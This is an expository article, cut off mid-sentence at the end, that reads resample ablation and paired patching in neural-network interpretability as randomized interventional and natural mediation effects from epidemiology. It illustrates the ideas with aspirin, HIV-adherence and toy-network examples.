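# Resample ablation and causal scrubbing read as randomized interventional effects

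## Background: replacing activations and measuring mediated effects

Resample ablation and causal scrubbing are techniques from interpretability, the field of AI research that studies how networks arrive at their outputs. Resample ablation is a way to find out what one part of a neural network does. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the chosen part's output with its output on another, randomly drawn input, and measures how much the network's final output changes. Causal scrubbing uses the same operation to test a hypothesis about how the network works, making all at once every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right.

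Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. A drug can act on a disease both directly and by changing something else in the patient, and a researcher may want to know how much of the benefit comes from each. One quantity epidemiologists devised for this, the randomized interventional effect, is defined by replacing each patient's own value of the intermediate variable with a random draw. Resample ablation does nearly the same thing to a network, so the epidemiological definitions let us state exactly what such an experiment estimates.

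### Overwriting part of a run

Once trained, a neural network is a fixed series of calculations. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from earlier ones. The final output is a probability for every possible next word. The same input produces the same numbers at every stage. The only randomness comes afterwards, if a program uses those probabilities to pick a word at random.

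*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes a network as a deterministic causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of interpretability methods, likewise treats the network's computational graph as a causal graph that runs from input to output.

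A component is any part of the network whose output an experimenter can replace. It may be a neuron (a single number in a layer), a whole layer, or an attention head, which carries information from one word position to another in a transformer, the design behind most language models. It may also be a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Researchers often prefer directions because, as Mueller and colleagues explain, the features people can understand do not always correspond to single neurons. However, someone must first find the direction, using tools that are not part of the network. A component's activation, written M(x), is the value it produces on input x.

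To overwrite an activation, the program runs the network up to the component, replaces the value just computed with another value m, and continues the run. Earlier and parallel computations stay the same, while everything that depends on the component is computed using m. Geiger and colleagues call this a hard intervention, in which a constant replaces one variable's rule and all the other rules stay in force. Y(x, m) denotes the measured outcome when the network runs on input x with the component set to m. The outcome could be the probability of the right answer, or the loss, which is the error score that training reduces. If m is the component's own activation M(x), the overwrite changes nothing, so Y(x, M(x)) is the ordinary outcome Y(x).

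The remaining choice is m. A component has no "off" value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing in training makes even zero a neutral state, and researchers have tried several replacement values. The reference input, x, is the input on which the network runs, and a source input, x', is any other input that supplies a replacement.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
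- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average activation over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to M(x') for a source input drawn at random.
- Paired patching sets it to M(x') for a fixed partner of x, an input that differs from x only in some chosen respect.

The source distribution is the rule for drawing source inputs. It may cover the whole dataset, only inputs that share some feature with x, or a single input paired with x.

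In a language model, a component produces one activation at every position in the text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed mean activations separately for each position, over 20,000 samples. For resample ablation, they drew a source text independently of the reference text and swapped activations position by position. If the source text was longer than the reference text, they used only the activations from its beginning.

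The names are not standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for the case where each input has its own counterfactual partner, which is called paired patching above. The two procedures can give quite different numbers on the same network, so anyone comparing published results has to check how the source inputs were chosen.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of replacement. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that kept only the components an analysis tool had selected as responsible for a prediction and replaced everything else. In one model, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros as the replacement, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The opposite test, which replaced the selected components and kept the rest, varied much less, with results of 81%, 74% and 75%. Using only the first test, a researcher would have judged the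 selected components much more favorably with zeros than with resampled values.

### Treatment, mediator and outcome

Mediation analysis studies effects that pass through intermediate variables. Its standard example comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001. A drug for a disease gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which either affects the disease itself or strengthens or weakens the drug. The drug is the treatment, the amount of aspirin is the mediator, and recovery is the outcome.

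Take a single patient. Let a = 1 mean that she gets the drug and a = 0 that she does not. M(a) is the aspirin she would take under treatment a, and Y(a, m) is her outcome if someone fixed both the drug, at a, and the aspirin, at m. If her aspirin intake follows its natural course, her outcome is Y(a), which equals Y(a, M(a)). Statisticians call all of these potential outcomes. Each is the result that would follow under a stated condition, whether or not the condition ever comes about. The total effect of the drug on her is

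TE = Y(1) − Y(0) = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

One way to look for a direct effect is to hold aspirin at the same level m in both conditions. This gives the controlled direct effect,

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m).

The controlled direct effect is useful for practical questions, such as whether the drug would still work if the hospital banned aspirin. But it depends on the level m at which aspirin is held, and it has no indirect counterpart, because holding aspirin constant cannot block the direct route while leaving the indirect route open.

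Natural effects get round this by using the aspirin level that this same patient would have reached under the other treatment. The natural direct effect gives her the drug but keeps her aspirin where it would have been without it:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The natural indirect effect then leaves her on the drug and lets the aspirin move to where the drug would have taken it:

NIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)).

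Adding the two lines cancels the term Y(1, M(0)) and leaves Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the total effect. This holds regardless of how drug and aspirin combine, and it also holds for a whole population if we average every term. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a tutorial for the human sciences, works in reverse, adding and subtracting the average of Y(1, M(0)) to split the total effect in two.

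There is a trap here, and it recurs in work on networks. One can just as well change the aspirin first, while the patient is still off the drug, and call that the indirect effect:

Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

Pearl defines the natural indirect effect this way. Robins and Greenland, whose 1992 paper introduced these ideas in epidemiology, called this version the pure indirect effect and the earlier one the total indirect effect. Adding the pure indirect effect to the direct effect measured with aspirin held at M(1) also gives the total effect. Adding it to the NDE above is guaranteed to give the total effect only in linear models.

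An example from Pearl shows how these effects differ. A patient takes aspirin if and only if she gets a drug, and the drug cures her only if she takes aspirin. We also assume that aspirin alone does nothing for her disease, and we score recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0. The drug's total effect on her is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, since the drug fails without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is 0 with aspirin withheld and 1 with aspirin supplied. The total indirect effect is 1, so adding it to the natural direct effect gives the total effect. The pure indirect effect, that of aspirin without the drug, is 0, so adding it to the natural direct effect gives 0, even though the drug cured her.

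When drug and mediator interact, no single amount of the drug's effect goes through the mediator. The order in which the two routes are switched on determines which one gets credit for the interaction. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, therefore do not regard having two pairings as a defect. For researchers asking whether there is any mediated effect at all, they recommend taking the direct effect first and the indirect effect second.

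Natural effects are difficult to study in medicine because they depend on the quantity Y(1, M(0)). To produce it, a doctor would have to give a patient the drug and also make her take exactly the amount of aspirin she would have taken without the drug. Once she has had the drug, nobody can find out how much that was. Randomization does not help, because it produces two comparable groups, and the definition involves the same person both with and without the drug. Nguyen and colleagues remark that no intervention short of time travel could bring about such a state. Researchers can still estimate the average natural effect in a population under assumptions about what else influences the mediator and the outcome, but no trial can check the estimate directly.

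### The activation as mediator

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A neuron or attention head takes the place of aspirin, because the input influences it and it influences the output. In their running example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the outcome is the probability that the model continues with "he" divided by the probability that it continues with "she". These probabilities were about 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. The treatment changed "nurse" to "man", which shifted the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4% and raised the ratio to about 13.1.

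To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they ran the model on the nurse prompt but set that neuron to its activation on the man prompt. To find the direct effect, they ran the model on the man prompt but held the neuron at its activation on the nurse prompt. Both experiments are instances of paired patching, and the notation carries over almost unchanged. If x is the nurse prompt and x' is the man prompt, the first experiment measures Y(x, M(x')), the outcome on x with the activation from x'.

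In an input such as the nurse prompt, the sentence frame corresponds to the patient and the noun to the treatment. Where the distinction matters, we write the input as a context c and a treatment a, the activation as M(c, a), and the outcome as Y(c, a, m). Then Y(c, 0, M(c, 1)) corresponds to the outcome of a patient who receives treatment 0 but takes the aspirin they would have taken under treatment 1. The context c is the same in Y and M, just as the patient was the same under both treatments.

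An experimenter can measure a network's output on x with the mediator M set to M(x'), the value it takes on x'. No doctor can do the equivalent with a patient, but with a network it takes three runs. The first run, on x, gives the ordinary outcome. The second, on x', gives M(x'). The third is on x again, with M(x') written in. The first run doesn't affect the second, because the network keeps no trace of it. Vig and colleagues note that this avoids the usual obstacle in causal inference, which is that nobody can observe one unit under two different interventions.

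Their indirect effect is the pure one, as *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out, so it and their direct effect need not sum to the total effect in a nonlinear network. To their surprise, the sum was still close to the total in GPT-2, the language model they mainly studied. This result concerns gender bias in one family of models and may not hold elsewhere.

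Interpretability researchers also use "indirect effect" more loosely than epidemiologists do. Mueller and colleagues define it as the intact outcome minus the outcome after setting the mediator to some alternative value, which may come from another input, be an average, or be zero. This is a natural indirect effect only when the value comes from the same context under the other treatment, and even then the order of subtraction gives it the opposite sign from the one above.

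A small network lets us work through the whole calculation by hand. Its two inputs, c and a, are each 0 or 1. The component of interest computes M = c + 2a. A second neuron computes D = 2a and carries the treatment, a, to the output by another route. The output is Y = max(0, M + D − 2), so it is zero unless M + D exceeds 2.

| c | a | M | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
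| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

With the context fixed at c = 1, the total effect of switching a from 0 to 1 is 3 − 0 = 3. To get the natural direct effect, we run the network on (1, 1) but set M to M(1, 0) = 1. The output is max(0, 1 + 2 − 2) = 1, so the natural direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the total indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2. These two effects always add up to the total effect, which is 3 here.

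To patch in the other direction, we run the network on (1, 0) and write in M(1, 1) = 3. The output is max(0, 3 + 0 − 2) = 1, so the pure indirect effect is 1. Adding it to the natural direct effect gives 2, which is 1 less than the total effect. The threshold causes this gap. Each route alone raises M + D by 2, but the first unit only brings the sum up to the threshold and doesn't change the output. Both routes together raise M + D by 4, and only one of those units is lost this way.

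The patched run on (1, 0) combines M = 3 with D = 0, which none of the four inputs produces. The corresponding state of a patient would be imaginary, but we can compute the network's output exactly with ordinary arithmetic, even though the network never reaches this combination without patching.

For the same reference input (1, 0), the intact output is 0, and it stays at 0 under both zero ablation and mean ablation, which writes in the average activation of 1.5. Resample ablation here draws the source input uniformly from all four inputs, including the reference input. Three of the possible activations, 0, 1 and 2, leave the output at 0, and the fourth, 3, raises it to 1, so the average over draws is 0.25. Paired patching with (1, 1) gave 1. These figures are exact, and the gap between 0.25 and 1 is due entirely to the source distribution. The fixed partner supplies the activation that the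 same context would have had under the other treatment, while a random draw usually supplies one from another context or from the treatment already in place.

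## Randomized interventional effects in epidemiology

Estimating natural effects in a population requires an assumption that trials can almost never check. Randomized interventional effects avoid this assumption by replacing the patient's own M(0), the aspirin she would have taken without the drug, with a random draw from the M(0) values of patients like her.

### What a trial leaves open

An invented version of the aspirin example has 100 patients. On the drug, 50 of them get headaches, and a patient recovers unless she has a headache and takes no aspirin. Of the 50 with headaches, 40 take aspirin, so 90 patients recover in total. Another 10 patients, who don't have headaches, take aspirin for other reasons. Without the drug, nobody recovers and nobody gets a headache, but 20 patients take aspirin anyway.

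A large trial that randomized the drug would reveal all of these numbers but not the natural direct effect. That effect depends on how many patients would recover on the drug if each took the aspirin she would have taken without it. The 50 who never get headaches recover in any case. The others recover only if they are among the 20 who would take aspirin without the drug. If all 20 are prone to the drug's headaches, 70 patients recover, and if none of them is, 50 do. If the two traits are unrelated, 10 of the 20 are prone to headaches and 60 patients recover. The trial data fit all three cases equally well because no patient is observed both with and without the drug.

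The usual solution is to assume that the traits are unrelated among patients who share the same covariates, C, such as age and sex, recorded before treatment. Formally, Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) given C. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) calls this kind of assumption cross-world independence, since its two quantities belong to conflicting treatments. In the example, the assumption gives 60.

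Researchers also have to assume that no unmeasured common cause links the treatment to the mediator, the treatment to the outcome, or the mediator to the outcome. Randomizing the treatment rules out the first two. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a test for the third that uses two trials. One randomizes both drug and aspirin, which gives four groups. The other randomizes only the drug and lets patients choose whether to take aspirin. If patients with the same drug and aspirin status fare differently in the two trials, something else influences both aspirin use and recovery. Our 100 patients would fail this test. On the drug without aspirin, half would recover if aspirin were randomized, but 40 of the 50 who chose to go without it recover.

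Cross-world independence has no such test, because it concerns the same patient both with and without the drug. Robins and colleagues allow an exception for the rare cases where a valid crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in turn, is feasible.

Passing the four-group test doesn't make the assumption safe either. Robins and colleagues show this with two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The "treatment" is which study a person belongs to, the mediator is whether they take ivermectin, and the outcome is poor vision nine months later. In the randomized trial, researchers assign ivermectin at random, and a clinic offers immune-suppressing drugs to anyone whose eyes react badly to it. In the observational study, people choose whether to buy ivermectin from local shops, and they have no clinic.

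Some people are keener on medical treatment than others. In the trial, keenness affects vision through use of the clinic, but it cannot affect who gets ivermectin. Outside the trial, it affects who takes ivermectin, and it affects vision only through ivermectin. So keenness is not a common cause of ivermectin use and vision in either study. But it influences both M(0), the ivermectin a person would take outside the trial, and Y(1, m), their vision inside it. Cross-world independence therefore fails, and an analyst who randomized both study membership and ivermectin would find no sign of the failure.

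The headaches in our example are a treatment-induced confounder, meaning a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn influences both mediator and outcome. Leaving headaches out of the analysis confounds the effect of aspirin on recovery, even if the drug is randomized. Treating them as a baseline covariate is also wrong, because the drug causes them. Y(1, M(0)) requires two values of the same patient's headache: the one she has on the drug, for its effect on recovery, and the one she has off it, for its effect on aspirin use. No data show both for the same patient. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators*, cite a proof that with such a confounder, natural effects cannot in general be recovered from data, even if researchers measured the confounder.

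Such confounders are common. They are "almost always" present in research on health inequalities, according to *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points*, because social and economic circumstances affect nearly everything else in a person's life. Treatments repeated over months also produce them easily, since a patient's response to an early dose can affect both her later behavior and her final health.

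### Drawing the mediator at random

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) defines the random draw G(a) by two properties. Among people with the same covariates C, G(a) has the same distribution as M(a). Given C, G(a) is also independent of everything else about the person, including her own M(a). For example, if aspirin intake is associated with how well patients with the same covariates would do on the drug, replacing each patient's intake with G(a) keeps the distribution of intake but removes that association.

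The interventional direct effect changes the treatment while drawing the mediator from its distribution without treatment:

IDE = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].

The interventional indirect effect keeps everyone on the treatment and changes the distribution from which the mediator comes:

IIE = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

Here E is the average over the population. Adding the two lines cancels E[Y(1, G(0))] and leaves what epidemiologists call the overall effect,

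OE = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].

Suppose no covariate distinguishes our 100 patients. G(0) gives aspirin to 20 of them at random. On average, 10 of those 20 have headaches on the drug, so 60 patients recover. G(1) gives aspirin to 50 at random, including on average 25 with headaches, so 75 recover. Since nobody recovers without the drug, the interventional direct effect is 0.60 and the interventional indirect effect is 0.15. The overall effect is 0.75, compared with 0.90 for the drug's ordinary total effect.

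The missing 0.15 comes from a difference in who takes the aspirin. On the drug, 50 patients take aspirin whether they choose for themselves or G(1) assigns it at random. Patients with headaches take 40 of the 50 doses when they choose for themselves, but only 25 when G(1) assigns the doses at random, so 15 more headaches go untreated. E[Y(1, G(1))] is therefore 0.75, while E[Y(1, M(1))] is 0.90.

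Finer covariates can remove the difference between the overall effect and the total effect. If doctors had a test that identified before treatment who would get headaches on the drug, its result could go into C. Random draws within each group would then give aspirin to 80% of the headache-prone and 20% of the rest, 90 patients would recover, and the two effects would be equal. The headache cannot go into C because it comes after treatment. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen also consider drawing from the whole population regardless of covariates, which also discards the associations that conditioning on C would preserve.

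### The formula for estimating it

Write a for the treatment a person receives and a' for the treatment whose mediator distribution supplies the draw. If nothing like the headaches is present, the average outcome is

E[Y(a, G(a'))] = Σ_c P(c) Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] P(m | a', c).

Every term on the right is an average or a frequency that researchers can observe. Within each covariate group c, they take the average outcome among people who received treatment a and had mediator value m, and weight it by how often m occurs in that group under treatment a'. They then average the results across groups, weighting each group by its size.

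Under cross-world independence, the same formula also gives the natural quantity E[Y(a, M(a'))]. An analyst can therefore compute one number and interpret it as either the interventional or the natural quantity, depending on which assumptions the study supports.

With a treatment-induced confounder L, the formula for the interventional quantity becomes

E[Y(a, G(a'))] = Σ_c P(c) Σ_l Σ_m E[Y | a, l, m, c] P(l | a, c) P(m | a', c).

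The average outcome now comes from people who also share the confounder value l, so headaches no longer distort the comparison between aspirin takers and others. The factor P(l | a, c) is the frequency of that value under the treatment actually given, because the treatment can affect L. The last factor is the frequency of m under a'. It does not depend on l, because m is drawn without regard to the person's headaches.

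Replacing that last factor with P(m | a, l, c) would give the ordinary average E[Y(a)]. In the example, half the patients on the drug have no headache and recover. The other half recover if they take aspirin, which they do with probability 0.5 under G(1) and 0.8 ordinarily. The recovery rate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 under G(1) and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 ordinarily.

The formula still assumes that, within levels of C, no unmeasured variable confounds the relationship between the treatment and either the mediator or the outcome. It also assumes that, given C, L and the treatment, no unmeasured variable confounds the relationship between the mediator and the outcome. Finally, every combination of values that enters the sum must occur in the data. If every patient with a headache took aspirin, nobody could estimate from the records what would happen to these patients without it.

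### How the definition developed

According to Miles, James Robins was the first to discuss an average outcome of this kind, in 2003. Robins pointed out that researchers could estimate it even with a treatment-induced confounder and without assuming cross-world independence.

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, a 2006 conference paper, defined direct effects without using potential outcomes. They described an experimenter who sets the treatment and then draws the mediator from a chosen distribution. The direct effect is the change in average outcome when the treatment changes and that distribution stays the same. They called this a standardized direct effect, after the practice of comparing death rates in two places as if both had the same mix of ages. The experimenter may choose any distribution that does not depend on the treatment.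 If the distribution always gives the same value, the result is the controlled direct effect.

Didelez and colleagues defined the natural direct effect using the mediator's distribution at the baseline treatment. They added the condition that, once the mediator's value and the chosen covariates are known, how that value came about must not affect the outcome. This condition guarantees that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. They treat the natural effect as undefined when a treatment-induced confounder violates the condition, as the headaches do here.

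Didelez and colleagues also looked for real studies that could produce a natural effect. In a placebo trial, only some patients get the active ingredient, but everyone gets a tablet, so the psychological effect of being treated arises in the same way for all. If the ingredient has a noticeable side effect, however, patients may guess which tablet they got, and the design no longer works. Such designs are rare, and the group concluded that researchers would often do better to choose for themselves which mediator distribution to study.

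Sara Geneletti, whose doctoral work supplied the idea of standardizing, published her own account in 2007, again without potential outcomes. She and her co-authors on the 2006 paper equated their effects with natural effects in models that have no treatment-induced confounder. Mark van der Laan and Maya Petersen, who had worked on the problem since *Estimation of Direct and Indirect Causal Effects in Longitudinal Studies* (2004), proposed another interpretation in 2008. They averaged each person's controlled direct effects across the levels of the mediator, using the mediator's distribution without treatment. The population average of the result is the interventional direct effect.

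Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and Robins combined these ideas in 2014. They wrote the effects in terms of potential outcomes, defined them in the presence of a treatment-induced confounder, and named them randomized interventional analogs of natural effects. Miles considers this the most widely adopted version. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen extended it to treatments and mediators that change over time, and researchers still use it when natural effects cannot be identified. For example, *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* applies it to a leukemia study with a treatment-induced confounder.

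### An HIV treatment example

Miles uses data on HIV patients in Nigeria to show what such an estimate means. The patients were treated in a program run by Harvard under the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. He compares two three-drug regimens, one containing zidovudine (AZT) and the other tenofovir (TDF). The outcome is virologic failure, meaning a viral load above 1,000 copies per milliliter at both 12 and 18 months. The mediator is adherence over the second six months of treatment, measured by pill counts and divided into three levels with cutoffs at 80% and 95%. The baseline covariates include age, sex, viral load and hospital.

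An earlier analysis, which assumed no treatment-induced confounder, estimated the natural indirect effect at 0.0014. The estimate was not statistically significant, but Miles treats it as the true value for illustration. Under the same assumption, the same formula also gives the interventional indirect effect. Read as an interventional effect, 0.0014 means that if all patients received the AZT regimen, their risk of virologic failure would be 0.14 percentage points higher with adherence drawn at random from the levels that patients with the same baseline covariates would reach on the AZT regimen than with adherence drawn at random from the levels such patients would reach on the TDF regimen.

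If 0.0014 were a natural indirect effect, it would instead describe patients on the AZT regimen whose adherence changes from their own level on that regimen to their own level on the other, a change that switching regimens would cause in the same person. An interventional effect can differ from zero even when no individual has an indirect effect. Without further assumptions, it is therefore not evidence that adherence mediates the regimen's effect on virologic failure for any patient.

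Even the interventional interpretation of 0.0014 is doubtful for the real patients. Toxic side effects and adherence in the first six months could both depend on the regimen and influence later adherence and virologic failure. Miles cites earlier work arguing that toxicity probably is such a confounder. If so, the longer formula with L is needed, and the result may not be 0.0014.

### Changing a population's distribution

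Some epidemiologists consider interventional effects useful in their own right, not merely as a fallback. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen consider how much of a racial disparity in health is due to socioeconomic status. A natural effect would require the socioeconomic status that a particular Black person would have had if they had been white, which most people find strange or meaningless. For an interventional effect, one asks how much of the disparity would remain if Black people had the same distribution of socioeconomic status as white people. One could try to bring about that change without deciding what any individual's life would have been like as a member of another race.

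Related definitions involve no intervention on race, only a change in the socioeconomic distribution of the Black population. Miles notes that the resulting effect can help find ways to reduce a disparity whether or not race causes the difference in socioeconomic status.

Whether this defense succeeds depends on what the researcher wants to know. Nguyen and colleagues separate studies that try to explain a treatment's total effect from studies that ask what some intervention on treatment and mediator would achieve. A health department planning an adherence program is asking the second kind of question, and it may want to shift the distribution of adherence. But matching the exact distribution seen under another regimen could be an odd goal, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend a wider class of interventional effects that lets researchers specify the change they care about. A researcher who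 asks why one regimen fails more often than another is asking the first kind of question and still needs the natural effect.

Other definitions avoid setting the mediator to a chosen value. Judith Lok's organic effects rely on an intervention that shifts the mediator's distribution without fixing its value for each person. Separable effects, which Robins and Richardson introduced, divide the treatment into components instead. In an example from Robins and colleagues, the treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure, and the outcome is a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in smoke do not affect blood pressure. A smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a non-smoker but take in everything else in the smoke, so their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)).

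Researchers can predict the rate of heart attacks among smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes from data on ordinary smokers and people who have quit, provided that nothing else confounds blood pressure with heart attacks. The prediction uses the same formula as the natural effect, but a later trial of nicotine-free cigarettes can prove it wrong. Researchers don't have to set anyone's blood pressure, but they do need a treatment with real parts that someone could separate, and good reason to believe that each part acts only along its own causal path.

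## Writing a resample ablation as a causal effect

An interventional effect is a difference between two averages over a stated population, with the mediator drawn from a stated distribution. Resample ablation also gives a difference between two averages, but papers do not always make clear what the averages cover. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that researchers often leave implicit.

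*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends writing every score as an average over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim, even on the same network. In one example, a test swaps each of several internal variables with probability p. The score measures how well an explanation holds up under mild disturbance when p = 0.1 and under much more severe disturbance when p = 0.5.

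### Five things to state

To write an ablation as a causal effect, an experimenter has to state five things:

1. The unit, which is whatever stays the same between the conditions.
2. The treatment, which is whatever differs between them.
3. The mediator, which is the component, including the word positions at which its activation changes.
4. The source distribution, including whether the draw depends on the reference input.
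5. The contrast, which consists of the outcome and the two averages to subtract.

The unit and the treatment are the hardest parts to define because, unlike a clinical trial, an experiment on a network has no patients. Whether the experiment has a unit depends on how its inputs are related.

### Prompts that share a template

Suppose we build prompts from many sentence frames by filling each with either "nurse" or "man". The unit is the frame, or context, c. The treatment a is the noun, with a = 0 for "nurse" and a = 1 for "man". The mediator is the component's activation, M(c, a).

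If the source is the same frame with the other noun, as in the experiments of Vig and colleagues, the result is a natural effect. To get an interventional effect, the experimenter draws a second frame, C', independently of the first and takes the activation from that:

IIE = E[Y(C, 1, M(C', 1))] − E[Y(C, 1, M(C', 0))].

M(C', a) corresponds to G(a) in the patient example. It is a random draw from the activations the component produces under treatment a, unrelated to the frame the network is running on. The experimenter can also group the frames, such as by length, and draw C' only from the group that contains C. This corresponds to drawing a patient's aspirin from patients with the same covariates.

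If every group contains a single frame, C' is always C, and the interventional effect becomes the natural effect. This is because a network's activation depends only on its input, so fixing the context and treatment leaves only one possible value, whereas patients with identical covariates can still differ in how much aspirin they take. Paired patching is therefore the limiting case of an interventional effect, with the whole context as the covariate.

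Suppose the two contexts of the small network from the first section are equally likely. When a = 1, the network outputs M. Since M(C', 1) is 2 or 3 and M(C', 0) is 0 or 1, the interventional indirect effect is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. When a = 0, activations of 0 and 1 both give an output of 0, so the interventional direct effect is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The two effects add up to 2.5, the average total effect. The average natural indirect effect is also 2, although natural and interventional effects are not always equal.

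### Whole inputs with no template

Many experiments use ordinary text, where one passage differs from another in almost every word. The treatment is then the whole input x, and the only thing that stays the same between conditions is the network itself. For two inputs x and x', the quantity

Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x'))

is the natural indirect effect of changing the input from x' to x, in the version that switches on the direct route first. It needs no template, since the network can run on x with the activation from any x'.

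Now suppose the experimenter draws X and X' independently from the same dataset and averages this effect over all pairs. The average of the patched outcomes is

Σ_x Σ_x' P(x) P(x') Y(x, M(x')) = Σ_x Σ_m P(x) P(M = m) Y(x, m).

The left side averages natural effects over all pairs of reference and source inputs. The right side groups the source inputs that produce the same activation m, so the replacement is a draw from the component's overall distribution of activations, as in resample ablation. Averaging natural effects over pairs therefore gives the same number as resample ablation.

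In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write resample ablation in the second form, as an integral over the distribution of activations. In practice, they approximate the integral by averaging over a sample of source inputs.

The average drop in the outcome depends on whether an input can serve as its own source. Swapping an activation with itself changes nothing, so excluding such swaps in a dataset of n inputs multiplies the average drop by n/(n − 1). This increases the drop by a third for the four-input network and by less than a thousandth for a dataset of 1,209 prompts.

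The equality depends on the source being independent of the reference. It can fail if each input has a fixed partner, or if the source has to share some feature with the reference. In the small network, ablating the same component lowers the average output by different amounts depending on how the source is chosen. With independent draws from all four inputs, the average output falls from 1.25 to 0.875, a drop of 0.375. The drop is 0.75 if the source always has the same context as the reference and the other treatment, and 0 if the source is a random input with the same treatment as the reference.

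### What plain resample ablation measures

Plain resample ablation averages indirect effects over pairs of inputs, but the result is not an indirect effect in the sense of a component's share of an overall change. The reference and source inputs come from the same distribution, so the average total effect of changing the input from X' to X, E[Y(X)] − E[Y(X')], is zero. In the small network, the natural indirect effects average 0.375 and the matching direct effects average −0.375, so they cancel.

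The two terms in

E[Y(X, M(X))] − E[Y(X, M(X'))]

differ in only one respect. The network runs on the same inputs in both, and the component takes each of its values equally often. What changes is whether the activation matches the input. Plain resample ablation measures what is lost when the activation is cut loose from its input, which we can call dependence removal. On the small network this is 0.375, while the interventional indirect effect of the treatment through the same component is 2.

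The 0.15 lost in the aspirin example when the doses went to random patients is a quantity of this kind. It measures the value of the right people taking the aspirin, not an effect of the drug.

If the outcome is a straight-line function of the activation, there is a simple formula for the loss. Let

Y(x, m) = α(x) + β(x)m,

where α(x) is the contribution of the rest of the network and β(x) is how much one unit of activation matters on input x. The intact average is E[α(X)] + E[β(X)M(X)]. Under resampling, the activation is independent of β(X), so the average becomes E[α(X)] + E[β(X)]E[M(X)]. Subtracting gives

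E[β(X)M(X)] − E[β(X)]E[M(X)] = Cov(β(X), M(X)).

The covariance is positive if the activation tends to be high on the inputs where a high activation helps. In the aspirin example, let h be 1 for a patient with a headache and m be 1 for a patient who takes aspirin. Recovery on the drug is (1 − h) + hm, so β is h. Of the 100 patients, 50 have a headache, 50 take aspirin, and 40 have a headache and take aspirin. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, as before.

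Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, and one component's output, m, is +1 whenever the right answer is yes and −1 whenever it is no. The outcome is the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The component adds m to the margin if the right answer is yes and subtracts m if it is no, and the rest of the network contributes 2. In the intact network, the component therefore contributes 1 and the margin is 3 on every question.

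In a dataset with equal numbers of yes and no questions, a resampled activation helps half the time and hurts half the time, so the average margin falls by 1, to 2. If 90% of the answers are yes, β(X) and M(X) both average 0.8 and their product is always 1, so the drop is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If all the answers are yes, resampling leaves the activation unchanged and the drop is 0. Setting the component to zero would lower the margin by 1 in all three datasets, but resampling detects the component's contribution only if its activation varies with the input.

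The result also depends on the choice of outcome. Suppose the researcher records the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" on every question, regardless of the right answer. Then β is 1 throughout, and the covariance is 0 even in the balanced dataset. The swaps change the output on half of the pairs, but they raise it as often as they lower it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of the average change, which allows this kind of cancellation. Its faster approximation takes the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging.

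An error score avoids the problem differently. If the component's activation m is the model's whole prediction and the outcome is the squared error (t(x) − m)² against the target t(x), resampling raises the average error by 2Cov(t(X), M(X)). The error therefore rises when the activation is positively correlated with the target, even though each unit of activation moves the prediction by the same amount.

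Restricting the source inputs splits the covariance into parts. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) tested whether 11 channels in a maze-playing network depend only on the position of a piece of cheese. A channel here is one of the grids of numbers that a layer produces from the image of the maze. In one condition, the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. In the other, they came from any maze. If φ is the cheese position and the outcome has the straight-line form, then

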